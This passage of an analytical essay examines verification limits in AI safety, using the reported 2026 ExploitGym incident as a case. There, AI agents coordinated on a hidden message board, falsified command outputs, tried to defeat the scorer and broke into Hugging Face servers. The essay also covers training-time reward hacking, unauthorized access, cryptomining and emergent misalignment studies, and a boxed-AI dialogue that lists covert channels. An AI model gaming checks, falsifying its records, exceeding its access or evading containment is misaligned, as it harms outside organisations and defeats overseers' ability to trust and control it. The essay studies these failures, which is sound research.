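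A difference that large is possible because the horizon is the task length at which a model's success rate crosses 50%. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 100 hours, completes three honestly, and passes four more by exploiting the scoring. Its success rate is 30% if the cheats count as failures, which puts its horizon below 100 hours, and 70% if they count as successes, which puts its horizon above 100 hours. Neither count is clearly right. Counting a cheat as a failure understates the model's ability if it could have solved the task honestly. METR did not treat either figure as a robust measurement, and it considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

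### What engineering can repair

Engineers can precisely describe and remove many of these failures. Developers can patch faults in the kernel and the software around it, and evaluators can use the patched versions, list the axioms each proof uses, and forbid native_decide. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend that benchmark authors use the Lean keyword proof_wanted instead of sorry. Later code can use a statement that ends in sorry as if it were proved, so a prover could cite the problem as its own solution. The keyword proof_wanted records the statement without making it available in this way. They also advise turning off a feature that silently adds missing variables, because it can hide a translator's typing error. Programs can search for hazards such as subtraction that stops at zero, because the condition for safety is a formal statement that Lean can try to prove.

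No program can check exactly whether a Lean statement means what a person intended, because the intention exists only in ordinary language or in someone's head. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested whether language models could check this approximately by asking them about six types of error in each of 92 problems with errors that people had already identified. The most accurate model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning, found 87% of the errors, but only 30% of its warnings were correct. It did worst on statements that misrepresent a problem without leaving anything out. Such a model can help people decide where to look first, but they still have to make the final judgment.

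With comparator, a user who trusts the tool and the imported libraries needs to understand the theorem in the challenge file, which may be a page long, but not the proof, which may run to thousands of pages. Lean's developers use this arrangement for a public leaderboard, where people review each new problem and comparator checks the solutions.

When a problem asks for an answer as well as a proof, even comparator can't check whether the answer is the kind the user wanted. Its documentation gives the example of a challenge that leaves a gap for the solver's verdict on the Riemann hypothesis and asks for a proof that the hypothesis is equivalent to the verdict. The user wants "true" or "false", but a solver could fill the gap with the Riemann hypothesis itself and prove the equivalence in one step. Comparator would accept this, so its documentation says that something or someone else must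 always check such answers. Engineers could write a rule against this particular answer, but solvers can disguise a restatement in many ways, and a rule that caught them all would have to define what makes an answer informative.

Strong provers can also expose wrong formal statements. Volunteers have translated many of Paul Erdős's open problems into Lean, and Aristotle, a prover from Harmonic, proved the formal version of problem 124 without human help. The proof was trivial because the formal version was weaker than what Erdős had meant, which nobody had noticed until then. AlphaEvolve exposed weak verifiers in much the same way. In both cases, people recognized the mistake because the result was suspiciously easy or impossibly good. They would not have this warning if a wrong statement required a long and difficult proof.

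## Agents that act outside the task to pass the check

A prover that exploits a badly translated theorem cheats only through the proof it submits, but an agent with a command line and a network connection can also look for the answer elsewhere, tamper with the program that scores it, or break into a computer that holds useful information. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI tried all three during a test of hacking skill.

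### The Hugging Face incident

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. Each requires an agent to break into a piece of software through a known flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. OpenAI turned off its usual safeguards against hacking to measure the models' full ability. Each agent worked in a sandbox that was supposed to isolate it from the other agents and the internet.

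Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened from about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the agents' messages. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organizations. OpenAI gave them six days on its premises. They found that on July 8 some agents noticed traces of others in an internal service that supplied software packages, and began leaving messages there. By July 13, about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched were using this improvised message board. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and a few assigned work to hundreds of others.

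On July 10, one agent found login credentials exposed on the internet that worked for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The next morning the same agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers reveal private data, and hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in. About 700 took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours beforehand, more than 90% joined.

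According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident (2026), the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face shut the agents out on July 13, and OpenAI connected the attack to its own test a week later. An unreleased research model ran about 95% of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol ran the rest.

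### What the agents were looking for

Many of the tasks were probably impossible, because the flaw that the agent had to use could not lead to the flag. In OpenAI's own tests, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of all tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could calculate the right answer to any task without breaking into anything. Most did not trust this shortcut because they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a scorer would also read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had not used the intended flaw. The agents spent days trying to defeat this check, but OpenAI had not implemented it, so a calculated flag would have passed.

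The agents tried to replace the target software with an easier version, falsify the records of their own actions, and interfere with the scorer. In at least 96 transcripts, an agent falsified the recorded output of commands, though all the cases Wijk and colleagues found were small trials. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of these attempts. The agents hoped to find records of earlier ExploitGym runs there that would reveal how the scorer worked.

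Wijk and colleagues had an AI model label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Motive in the agent's written reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
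| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target software | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 of the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer, and about 30 were mainly looking for solutions or earlier attempts. OpenAI's report puts more weight on the search for solutions. The accounts conflict less than they seem to, because most agents had both motives and records of earlier attempts could serve either purpose.

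In the transcripts, agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and one gave its reason for continuing as "task impossible, peers doing it." This is evidence against an early account by Fortune (2026), which suggested that the models may not have considered their work cheating. Only three to six agents considered alerting a person, and none did.

The agents seem to have been aiming more for the scorer's approval than for the formal property, which here would be a working exploit of the given flaw. An agent trying only to produce a working exploit would have had no use for the scorer's source code. These agents put their effort into whatever they expected the scorer to examine.

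A simple version of this explanation, in which each agent tries to get its own pass, doesn't account for some of the behavior. Several agents ran experiments that could ruin their own scores and whose results would reach only the others. Many of these agents had already seen a calculated flag and thought the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they had little to lose. But one agent with a very large remaining budget hesitated, then agreed to end its run early after others urged it to. Another protected its own score by deleting an experiment minutes before submitting, because it estimated a more than 10% risk of spoiling its result and a less than 5% chance of a benefit.

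The evidence has limits. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, did most of the reading for Wijk and colleagues, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents it described. Wijk and colleagues caught several of its errors and expect others remain. An agent's written reasoning may also omit some of what caused its behavior.

### Training that rewarded going outside the task

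OpenAI then reviewed the training of the model behind most of the attack and found the same kind of behavior. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing it, using only a tool that compared outputs. The agent gained access to the hidden original and copied it into its submission. In another, an agent had to save a social media post with a particular time on it, but the website offered no way to set the time. The agent took administrator control of its computer and changed the time. Both agents passed the check and earned a reward.

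OpenAI found that over one of the training runs that produced the model, agents increasingly probed their surroundings in unauthorized ways. They also cheated more often, mostly by finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history.

AlphaZero and AlphaEvolve did not show whether a search rewarded for passing a check would act outside its task if it could. In these training runs the agents could, and training reinforced any attempt that passed the check, including some that acted on other parts of the computer. Training on checkable tasks therefore did not keep optimization within the tasks.

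Other developers have run into milder forms of the problem. *Avalon-M1* (2026), which trained groups of AI agents on shared rewards, reports 305 fixes to 114 collections of training environments during a single run. Some environments leaked their answers, for example through a finished solution left on a hidden branch of the project's files. Others were broken, including 982 tasks that lacked a program they needed. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes coding agents that passed tests with solutions they had found in the environment or fetched over the network. Its developers built a "hack agent" to search for remaining leaks, fixed what it found, and repeated this until it found none. This helps, but a model that becomes more capable during training may find leaks that the hack agent missed.

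### Misconfigured evaluations and stolen computing power

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models, like OpenAI's, had broken into real organizations. Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three organizations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that a malicious software package published by Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems.

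A misconfigured evaluation can lead an agent to cause harm without trying to cheat. If a tester tells an agent to attack a practice network but a setup mistake directs it to a real company, the agent might break into that company while following its instructions. But OpenAI's agents often wrote that Hugging Face was off limits and then attacked it anyway. We could tell which case the Claude models fit by reading what they wrote when they saw signs that a target was real.

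Agents have also taken resources during training, and the clearest cases in OpenAI's report concern access. In May 2026, an agent working on a spreadsheet task couldn't open the linked files it needed, so it tried to reach the internet through the internal package service. A few days later, another agent left a note there asking if anyone could upload a missing file. Later that month, agents used login credentials they had found online to set up their own relay to the internet. The theory of instrumental goals predicts this behavior, because the access would have helped the agents finish their tasks. During the July attack, agents also took over a cloud workspace belonging to another company's customer and used it as a base.

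In *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper about training an agent called ROME, researchers at Alibaba report that a firewall flagged suspicious traffic from their training servers. They matched the alerts to particular training episodes and found that the agent had, without being asked, opened a connection to an outside computer and used graphics processors to mine cryptocurrency. They describe this as an instrumental side effect of reinforcement learning, but it is hard to see how mining would have raised the agent's reward. The case documents an agent taking resources, but it is weaker evidence that the agent took them to do better at its task.

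### Whether cheating on code spreads to other misconduct

A model that training rewards for a trick might learn only that trick, or it might learn something broader about how to behave. Betley and colleagues (2025) had already found that training models to write insecure code made some of them give malicious advice and claim that AI should enslave humans, a kind of spread that researchers call emergent misalignment. But those models learned by imitating examples, so they had no reward to exploit.

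In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) tested how rewards affect a model trained at Anthropic. They first taught the model about ways to cheat on programming tests, in most cases by training it on invented documents that described the cheats. Then they trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing ones with known loopholes. In one cheat, the program quits before any test runs, in a way that makes the testing software record a success.

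The model's scores on separate tests of misconduct rose at about the same time as it learned to cheat, although nobody had trained it on those behaviors. When the researchers asked about its goals, about half of its answers included reasoning about pretending to share its developers' values. When they asked it to work on code for research into detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training with chat conversations made it behave well in chats, but much of the misconduct remained when it acted as an agent on longer tasks.

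The researchers reduced the spread by adding a line to the instructions during reinforcement learning that described cheating as acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its final misalignment scores were 75% to 90% lower. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) gives the wording of five such instructions. The most permissive is a request to cheat at every opportunity because this helps people find flaws in their tests. The strictest includes a warning that "only dangerously misaligned AIs" would use such hacks.

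The tasks, checks and rewarded cheats were much the same with and without permission to cheat, but the resulting models differed a great deal. The reward alone therefore didn't determine what the model learned to aim at, which supports Turner's argument that training with rewards needn't produce a system that seeks reward.

Later studies have found that cheating is easy to reproduce but its spread to other misconduct is harder. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK government's AI Security Institute, repeated the Anthropic experiment in 2026 with openly available models. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, which reviews this work, reports that all four models it lists, with 7 billion to 120 billion parameters, cheated consistently. But a comment on the post by Golechha and colleagues points out that the models' rates of misconduct were low and the margins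 of error wide. The study therefore reveals little about inoculation prompting. The review's own experiment used reinforcement learning alone, and its model learned to cheat without becoming severely misaligned.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tried to produce the protective effect by training models on about 56,000 invented documents that present cheating on tests as compatible with good behavior. The models then went through reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, with a patched version of the same problems as a control. The documents did not protect the models from emergent misalignment. Permission seems to work when it is part of the instructions at the moment of cheating, while training on such documents beforehand does not have the same effect.

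*Countdown-Code* (2026) measured whether cheating carries over when the prompt changes. In its number puzzle, a model writes an arithmetic expression but can also alter the test. Two small models cheated almost every time in training when an instruction pointed to the loophole, but almost stopped when the instruction was removed. This suggests the habit was tied to a particular prompt, although the experiment covers only one kind of task.

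In these experiments, rewarding a model for cheating sometimes made it behave badly elsewhere. The results vary with the model, what it has read about cheating, and how its instructions describe the cheating. The studies differ in several of these ways at once, so we cannot tell from them which matters most.

### Four explanations

The first explanation for the Hugging Face attack is that training had made the model aim for a passing verdict. This accounts for the interest in the scorer and the falsified records. It doesn't explain as well why some agents gave up their own chances of passing, unless they had come to aim for the whole group to pass.

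Faulty containment is another explanation for the Hugging Face breach. On June 27, a monitoring tool led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the package service to exchange messages, but the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On July 4, the agents' activity crashed the service. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests on July 7. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Better containment would probably have prevented the harm, but the gaps in containment don't explain why the agents looked for a way out.

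The third explanation is persistence. OpenAI had trained the research model to keep working for a long time and to cooperate with other agents. The more reasoning an agent could do, the more likely it was to join the message board. But an agent with more time has more chances to find a message board for any reason, so this pattern alone can't show that persistence was the cause. Instructions also mattered. In preliminary experiments after the incident, the model's tendency to attack outside systems fell more than a hundredfold when it ran with the software and instructions that OpenAI gives its customers, which encourage a model to stay within bounds.

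That result has two possible explanations. The instruction may make the model treat the boundary as a constraint in its own right, or it may imply that crossing the boundary would fail the check, which would deter a model that optimizes only for passing.

Finally, the agents may have been imitating people. Language models learn from a lot of writing about hackers, teams and competitions, and the agents often behaved like the people in it. They asked colleagues for approval and recruited volunteers, and one agent vetoed another's plan to email a stranger because it was social engineering. The inoculation results give this explanation some support, since what a model learns from cheating seems to depend on how its instructions describe the cheating. But imitation doesn't explain why unauthorized probing increased during reinforcement learning.

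These explanations are compatible, and several may be partly right. Each predicts a different result if someone changes the test.

| Explanation | Change to the test | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| The verdict is the target | Tell agents truthfully that only the flag counts and that nobody reads transcripts | Agents submit the calculated flag and stop |
| Faulty containment | Close the known gaps and count attempts to escape as well as successes | Few agents try to leave |
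| Persistence | Let agents report that a task is impossible | Attacks become rare |
| Imitation of people | Give the same tools and messages to the model as it was before reinforcement learning | It joins in about as often as the final model |

The first test distinguishes an agent that is aiming for a passing verdict from one that is only persistent, because a persistent agent that wanted to do the task properly would keep looking for a real exploit. The third test has a precedent in ImpossibleBench, where models cheated far less once they could report a faulty task. Researchers could run all the tests without targeting a real company by building an imitation of one inside a sealed network.

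The investigation by Wijk and colleagues did not cover how training produced the behavior. The Decoder reports that METR has called for independent inquiries into that question after such incidents, including whether specific training runs reinforced the misconduct, and expects a full inquiry to take weeks or months. An inquiry into this incident would also need access to the model, which OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted. OpenAI's own researchers had no access to it during the investigation.

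## Programs, designs and plans that take effect when used

The agents that broke into Hugging Face did harm while still working on a task. An artifact can also do harm after the search that produced it has ended, when people use it. Someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true can run a proof through a checker and delete it. But people want a program, a drug or a plan for its effects, and many of those effects are beyond what any checker can test.

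### How much of an artifact's behavior a check covers

The specification for a list-sorting routine has two parts. The output must be in order, and it must contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. Without the second part, a routine that always returned an empty list would pass. A proof can show that a routine meets both parts for every possible input, but this doesn't show that the routine is fast. A routine that tries every ordering until it finds the right one also meets the specification, and a list of 20 items has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings. Trying them all at a billion per second would take 77 years.

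An operating system does much more than sort, and its proofs cover a smaller share of what matters. Nora Ammann, in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, gives the example of seL4, a formally verified microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls how programs share the processor and memory. The proofs assume that the processor works as its makers describe, and they don't cover most of the other software on the machine. Similarly, the proof for the Lean ZIP program did not cover the runtime underneath it.

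The table ranks six artifacts, starting with the one whose check covers the most.

| Artifact | What a check can cover | What the check leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of a theorem | Whether it proves the formal statement | Whether the statement means what people intended |
| Sorting routine | Correct output for every input | Speed, memory use and hardware faults |
| Operating system | The code of its core, given assumptions about the processor | Most other software, hardware faults and misuse |
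| Drug | Its structure, its purity and how it binds in a laboratory | Most of its effects in the body, which need trials, and rare effects that trials miss |
| Factory design | Loads, flows and temperatures in an engineering model | Anything missing from the model |
| Political plan | Whether the budget adds up and the law permits it | How millions of people respond |

The ranking is rough, but coverage falls further down the table because more of what people care about happens outside the artifact, and because scientists have less exact rules for predicting it.

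### Checking a design against a model of the world

A program that checks the drawings for a bridge tests only whether a model of the bridge would stand up. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) makes this its main objection to proposals for proving that AI systems will behave safely in the physical world. It mainly criticizes *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which proposes checking an AI's outputs against a formal model of its surroundings. Dickson argues that a proof is about symbols, so any guarantee applies only to the model.

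Dickson's example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a tool called PropCheck to show that bugs in the lander's own code would not make the software fail. The result did not cover the landing or a short circuit in the lander's computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. If a mission has a 50% chance of failing, perfect software would reduce that only to about 40%.

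Biology is harder still. Dickson thinks that proving a virus harmless would require simulating it inside a human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of its kind covered 20 minutes of a single, unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The starting data would be just as hard to collect, since a map of one-millionth of a human brain filled 1.4 petabytes.

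Dickson's critics replied that he had attacked a stronger claim than the proposals made. Martinez Suñe pointed out that a safety specification can allow a stated probability of harm, so the approach doesn't promise zero failures. Another reader noted that the proposals include narrower guarantees, such as a DNA synthesizer that provably can't make certain pathogens. This is far easier to guarantee, because a program can compare each order with a list, but a new pathogen that isn't on the list would pass.

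Ammann, who co-wrote the paper with Dalrymple, argued that a model doesn't have to be exact if it errs on the safe side. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. For viruses, she suggested checking every protein that a virus makes against every protein on the surface of human cells, and rejecting any virus that might get in. This would also reject some useful gene therapies. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, said such biology was far beyond current science and estimated that about 40% of human RNA is still unexplained. Ammann's test also covers only human cells, so even a perfect version would pass a virus that kills wheat.

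The method works worst for the cases at the bottom of the table. A commenter on Ammann's post asked how anyone could build a safe-side model of human psychology. A model that allowed for every way people might react would probably reject every political plan. Ammann agrees that her approach suits power grids and supply chains better than problems that depend on what particular people do.

She also recommends monitoring a running system so that it can switch to a simpler backup when observations differ from the model's predictions. Any guarantee depends on the model being right, and monitoring tests whether it is, so a critic in the LessWrong discussion of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* went too far in objecting that monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. But a monitor can detect only differences in the quantities it measures.

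### A factory that meets its specification

Suppose a company uses a program to design the cooling system for a new factory. The system must remove 50 megawatts of heat and keep every machine below 60 °C at the lowest cost. The program searches millions of designs and tests each in a model of the factory's pipes, pumps and machines. In the model, a nearby river supplies unlimited water at 20 °C. The cheapest design to pass the tests pumps river water past the machines and back into the river.

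Warming a cubic meter of water by one degree takes about 4.2 million joules. In late summer, the river carries 2 cubic meters per second, so:

warming = 50 million joules per second ÷ (2 × 4.2 million) ≈ 6 °C

The water downstream reaches 26 °C, and trout die if the river stays above about 25 °C. The checker correctly verified that the system removes the heat and the machines stay cool. The program had no information about fish and could not build anything.

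A weaker search might have stopped at a design with cooling towers, which would have cost more but kept the heat out of the river. The stronger search did more damage because the model assigned no cost to heating the river. The company could add a rule that the river may warm by no more than 2 °C on average over each day. If electricity is cheap at night, the next design might run towers for 16 hours and send all the heat to the river for the other eight. That would meet the 2 °C average, but the river would still reach 26 °C every afternoon.

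### Systems that only write plans

Someone who knew about trout could have stopped the factory by reading the design. In his 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, Richard Ngo suggested a broader version of this safeguard, a general AI that states plans for a goal people give it but never carries them out. The system would keep its ability to search, and people could reject a plan, ask for another, or show it to experts before deciding whether to act on it.

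This removes one source of danger, but the system still aims at a real-world outcome. If it ranks plans by how likely they are to achieve the goal, a plan that readers approve will score higher than an equally good one that they reject. Persuasive wording or an omitted drawback could therefore raise a plan's score. Ngo also suggested aiming such a system at properties of the plan itself, such as deference to the user, which would make its target less dependent on outcomes.

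Yudkowsky thought that having people carry out an AI's plans was not a significant improvement. He argued that if a plan is powerful enough to save the world in human hands, the danger is in the plan, and that an AI whose plans are too weak to do much harm is nearly useless.

### The random-plan argument

Rob Bensinger made a similar argument in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. He imagines all the plans in some formal language that would achieve an extremely hard goal, such as inventing a fast-running simulation of a human brain. One of these plans is picked at random, with shorter plans more likely to be picked. He claims that carrying it out would very probably kill everyone.

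Bensinger's first reason is that success at something so hard usually requires knowledge and technology that could be used for many other dangerous things. He also expects plans that gather resources and eliminate threats to succeed more often. People would be obstacles to such plans because they use matter and energy that the plans could use, and they could build a rival AI.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* doubted that lethal plans would dominate just because the plan has to succeed. A simple calculation shows what this depends on. Suppose each extra bit of length makes a plan half as likely to come up. A modest plan succeeds with probability h. Adding steps that seize resources raises the probability to s but makes the plan k bits longer. Among plans that succeed, the odds of having picked the one that seizes resources are:

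odds = (s ÷ h) ÷ 2ᵏ

| Modest plan succeeds | Plan that seizes resources succeeds | Extra length | Odds of having picked the one that seizes resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 10 | 1 time in 2 | 20 bits | 1 to 210,000 |
| 1 time in a billion | 1 time in 2 | 20 bits | 480 to 1 |
| 1 time in a billion | 1 time in 2 | 40 bits | 1 to 2,200 |

This supports Bensinger's view that hard goals are more dangerous than easy ones, but his conclusion depends on how long the extra steps are, which nobody knows. A plan to buy a data center also gathers resources, but seizing resources would kill everyone only if it happened on a huge scale.

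The dangerous plan could also have an advantage because it is shorter. Telling someone to build a more capable AI and give it the job may take far fewer words than explaining how to simulate a brain. Veedrac, a writer on LessWrong, tells a story about a language model that isn't an agent and whose designers have limited its abilities to keep it safe. It answers a request by writing code, and running the code builds a larger system around the model that does act as an agent. Veedrac argues that the danger comes from how good the answer is, and that agents are just how it does damage.

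The story requires somebody to run code without understanding what it will do. A rule against running such code would protect people as long as they could tell what the code did. But developers now build agents out of language models on purpose, so the idea of building one no longer has to come from a model.

Bensinger's argument also assumes that plans from future AI systems will be more like random plans than like those of very clever people. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, objected that training doesn't pick at random from everything that works. He argued that any method of producing plans can be described as random sampling with some set of preferences, so Bensinger has to say what those preferences are and how they differ from a person's. Other critics pointed out that language models learn from human writing. Bensinger had already addressed this in his essay, arguing that a system can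 imitate people without thinking like them, just as a weather model can predict clouds without being a cloud.

Ngo objected to Bensinger's emphasis for another reason. He thinks the main worry is agents that try to achieve goals. Bensinger is right that a given plan has the same effects whoever wrote it, but the author affects which plan people receive, and a planner that also avoids side effects would choose from a different set of plans. The attack on Hugging Face gives mixed evidence. The agents made harmful plans that nobody had asked for, but they stole credentials and recruited helpers much as human hackers do, and a person reading the plans could have recognized them.

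### Whether people can check a powerful plan

Yudkowsky also makes a stronger claim, that if an AI output is powerful enough to protect the world by stopping everyone else from building a dangerous AI, people can't check it before they use it. He argues that if people could already stop everyone else themselves, they wouldn't need the AI's help, so the plan must rely on something they don't know, and they can't work out all its consequences. He compares them to people in the thirteenth century who couldn't tell from an air conditioner's design why cold air would come out.

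The first step doesn't always hold. People may fail to find a solution because the search is too long, even though they would recognize it at once. Proofs are the clearest case, and Yudkowsky himself allowed an exception for a proof of a single theorem that would save the world. Plans are different because their success depends on facts outside the text.

People can test some of those facts, however. Someone from the thirteenth century could turn on a working air conditioner and feel the cold air, which would confirm the effect they wanted but not reveal the others. Even engineers who understood the machines didn't know that the chlorofluorocarbons in early air conditioners could destroy the ozone layer until scientists discovered this in the 1970s.

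Yudkowsky's claim is strongest if the planner is trying to deceive its readers. An honest planner makes mistakes too, but it doesn't put them where readers are least likely to look. A reader may not be able to tell from the plan which kind of planner wrote it.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarized the debate, took a position between Ngo's and Yudkowsky's. A written plan can cause extinction only if it is too complicated for the people carrying it out to realize where it leads. Shah therefore thought that having people carry out the plans would raise the level of intelligence at which an AI becomes dangerous, possibly by enough that the AI could be very useful before reaching that level. Yudkowsky believes that no plan from an AI below that level would be enough, but he hasn't proved it, and nobody has produced one that would be.

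### Whether checking is easier than making

Much of this dispute depends on whether checking work is easier than doing it. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, gives several examples where it is. One is the code for a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write, though anyone can quickly check that the site works. That quick check covers whether photos load, but not whether a stranger can read private messages.

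Running a program once can prove that it crashes on a certain input. Showing that no input crashes it is much harder. A program that reads a single 64-bit number has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years. A formal proof can cover every input at once, but only if someone writes down what counts as a failure.

People are bad at finding bugs in a large body of code, but they can much more easily check a possible bug that has been pointed out to them. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike proposed using a second AI to point out possible bugs. The method works for the bugs that the second AI finds and reports. If it reports none, people still have to decide whether to believe it.

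In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), the alignment researcher John Wentworth disagrees with Paul Christiano, who expects that people will be able to delegate safety research to AI. Wentworth doubts that checking the work is easy enough. He says he can't write a test for which refrigerator is best for him, because he doesn't know his own long-term values well enough. He also imagines 100 workers who each make one part of a product that fails if any part is wrong. If each worker is right 99% of the time, the product works only 37% of the time, and when it fails, a worker may never find out whether their part was to blame. Hiring a contractor to write a program raises a similar problem, because describing exactly what the program should do can take as much work as writing it.

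One reply is that Wentworth shows only that checking is often hard, while Christiano claims that checking is easier than making. Someone who can't check every feature of a refrigerator is still better off buying one than building one. This is a good defense of ordinary delegation, where most hidden faults are only a nuisance, but it is less reassuring for a plan in which a single hidden fault could be fatal.

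Some things are easier to make than to check. A computer can easily multiply two primes of several hundred digits each, but someone who receives only the product has no practical way to confirm on an ordinary computer that it has exactly two prime factors. Checking is easy if the sender includes the factors. A customer can therefore refuse anything that comes without evidence they can check, which is roughly how defenders of Christiano's view respond to such examples.

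This works for proofs and for many programs. It works less well when a supplier can produce evidence that looks convincing but is wrong, and it doesn't help much when nobody knows what evidence would be sufficient, as with a political plan. Wentworth still thinks there is a significant chance that people will succeed in delegating most safety research to AI, but he doesn't expect it.

### Building in small, tested steps

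People who can't check a whole plan can carry out a small part, compare the results with what the planner predicted, and then decide whether to continue. Suppose the company builds its factory in five units, each of which releases 10 megawatts of heat into the river and warms it by about 1.2 °C. After the fourth, the river reaches 24.8 °C in late summer, and someone may notice that the trout are struggling. The company can then cancel the fifth unit, even though neither the specification nor the program mentioned fish.

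A small first step may not directly reveal a harm that would appear at full scale. A one-megawatt pilot plant would warm the river by only about 0.1 °C, and no fish would die. Engineers could still see the problem if they measured the warming and multiplied it by 50, but if they checked only the specification, they would conclude that the design was safe.

Checking a plan step by step also works only if any harm shows up soon enough for people to notice and can be reversed. The damage from chlorofluorocarbons took decades to become clear, and a newly released virus might spread too quickly for anyone to recall it. A plan can also look harmless until it is too late to stop. Asking the planner to predict the result of every step helps catch mistakes, but a deceptive planner could make sure all its early predictions came true.

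Yudkowsky's objection to learning from trial and error is that the first failure of a sufficiently powerful AI would leave nobody to learn from it. Christiano, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, accepts that alignment has to work on the first critical try, but thinks Yudkowsky often confuses this with the claim that earlier experiments and failures can't teach people anything. Engineers can learn a lot from the first five units of a dangerous technology, even if the sixth has to work the first time.

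For this to help, people have to act on what they learn. OpenAI had warning signs in the two weeks before its agents attacked Hugging Face, but it continued the tests.

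## What a safe theorem prover could be used for

An AI that only proves theorems avoids most of the problems with plans, because nobody has to follow its instructions or guess at their consequences. But even a prover far better than any mathematician would reduce the danger from other AI systems only if people could find theorems whose proofs would help.

### Alice, Bob and the provability oracle

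Yudkowsky examined this problem in a dialogue between Alice, who wants to build an AI that only answers questions, and Bob, who compares it with a "genie", an AI that carries out orders in the world. Bob says a question-answerer only 0.01% safer than a genie wouldn't be worth building, because a genie could do much more to protect people from other dangerous AIs. A question-answerer that replied by writing the code for a genie would be as useful as the genie, but no easier to make safe.

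Alice then proposes one restriction after another.

| Alice's proposal | Bob's response |
|---|---|
| Seal the computer in a chamber on the Moon, with one radio link | It might alter the radio waves through the currents in its own transistors |
| Run it inside three layers of simulation and tell it nothing about its hardware | It can still manipulate the people who read its answers |
| Tell it nothing about people | It may work out a great deal from its own code |
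| Limit each answer to a few bits | It can also send information by choosing when to answer |
| Fix the time of each answer | A few bits can't do anything interesting |
| Ask which of two policies would better protect the world from AI | Its answer could steer the future toward a hostile AI |
| Have it prove theorems chosen in advance, and let a verifier output only 0 or 1 | This might actually work, but it is useless |

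The last two proposals each produce a single bit. The AI comparing two policies could name either one as better, but a prover behind a sound verifier can influence the bit only by withholding a proof.

Alice suggests asking whether the Riemann hypothesis is provable in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, a standard set of axioms for mathematics. When Bob asks how that would save the world, she replies that the system could advance mathematics by more than people could manage in 200 years. Bob, speaking for MIRI, says its researchers spend most of their time working out which theorems to prove. He estimates that the system would have put some areas of mathematics decades ahead but MIRI's own work only a week or a month ahead.

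Alice's final idea is to let the system suggest theorems. Bob worries that it could then propose a framework for building AI with a dangerous trick hidden in it. A theorem 200 characters long can carry up to 1,600 bits of information. The verifier would still guarantee that each theorem was true, but the system would choose which true theorems people saw and so which AI designs they considered.

In an intermediate case, people write down a property and the system finds an object that has it. The system's freedom, in bits, is then the base-2 logarithm of the number of objects that qualify. If people ask for the prime factors of a number in increasing order, only one answer qualifies and the system has no freedom. If they ask for a program that sorts lists, a vast number of programs qualify, and the system could hide a message in the variable names. People could ask for the alphabetically first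 program that works, but the system would then have to prove that no earlier program works, which is usually much harder.

### What people could learn from one bit

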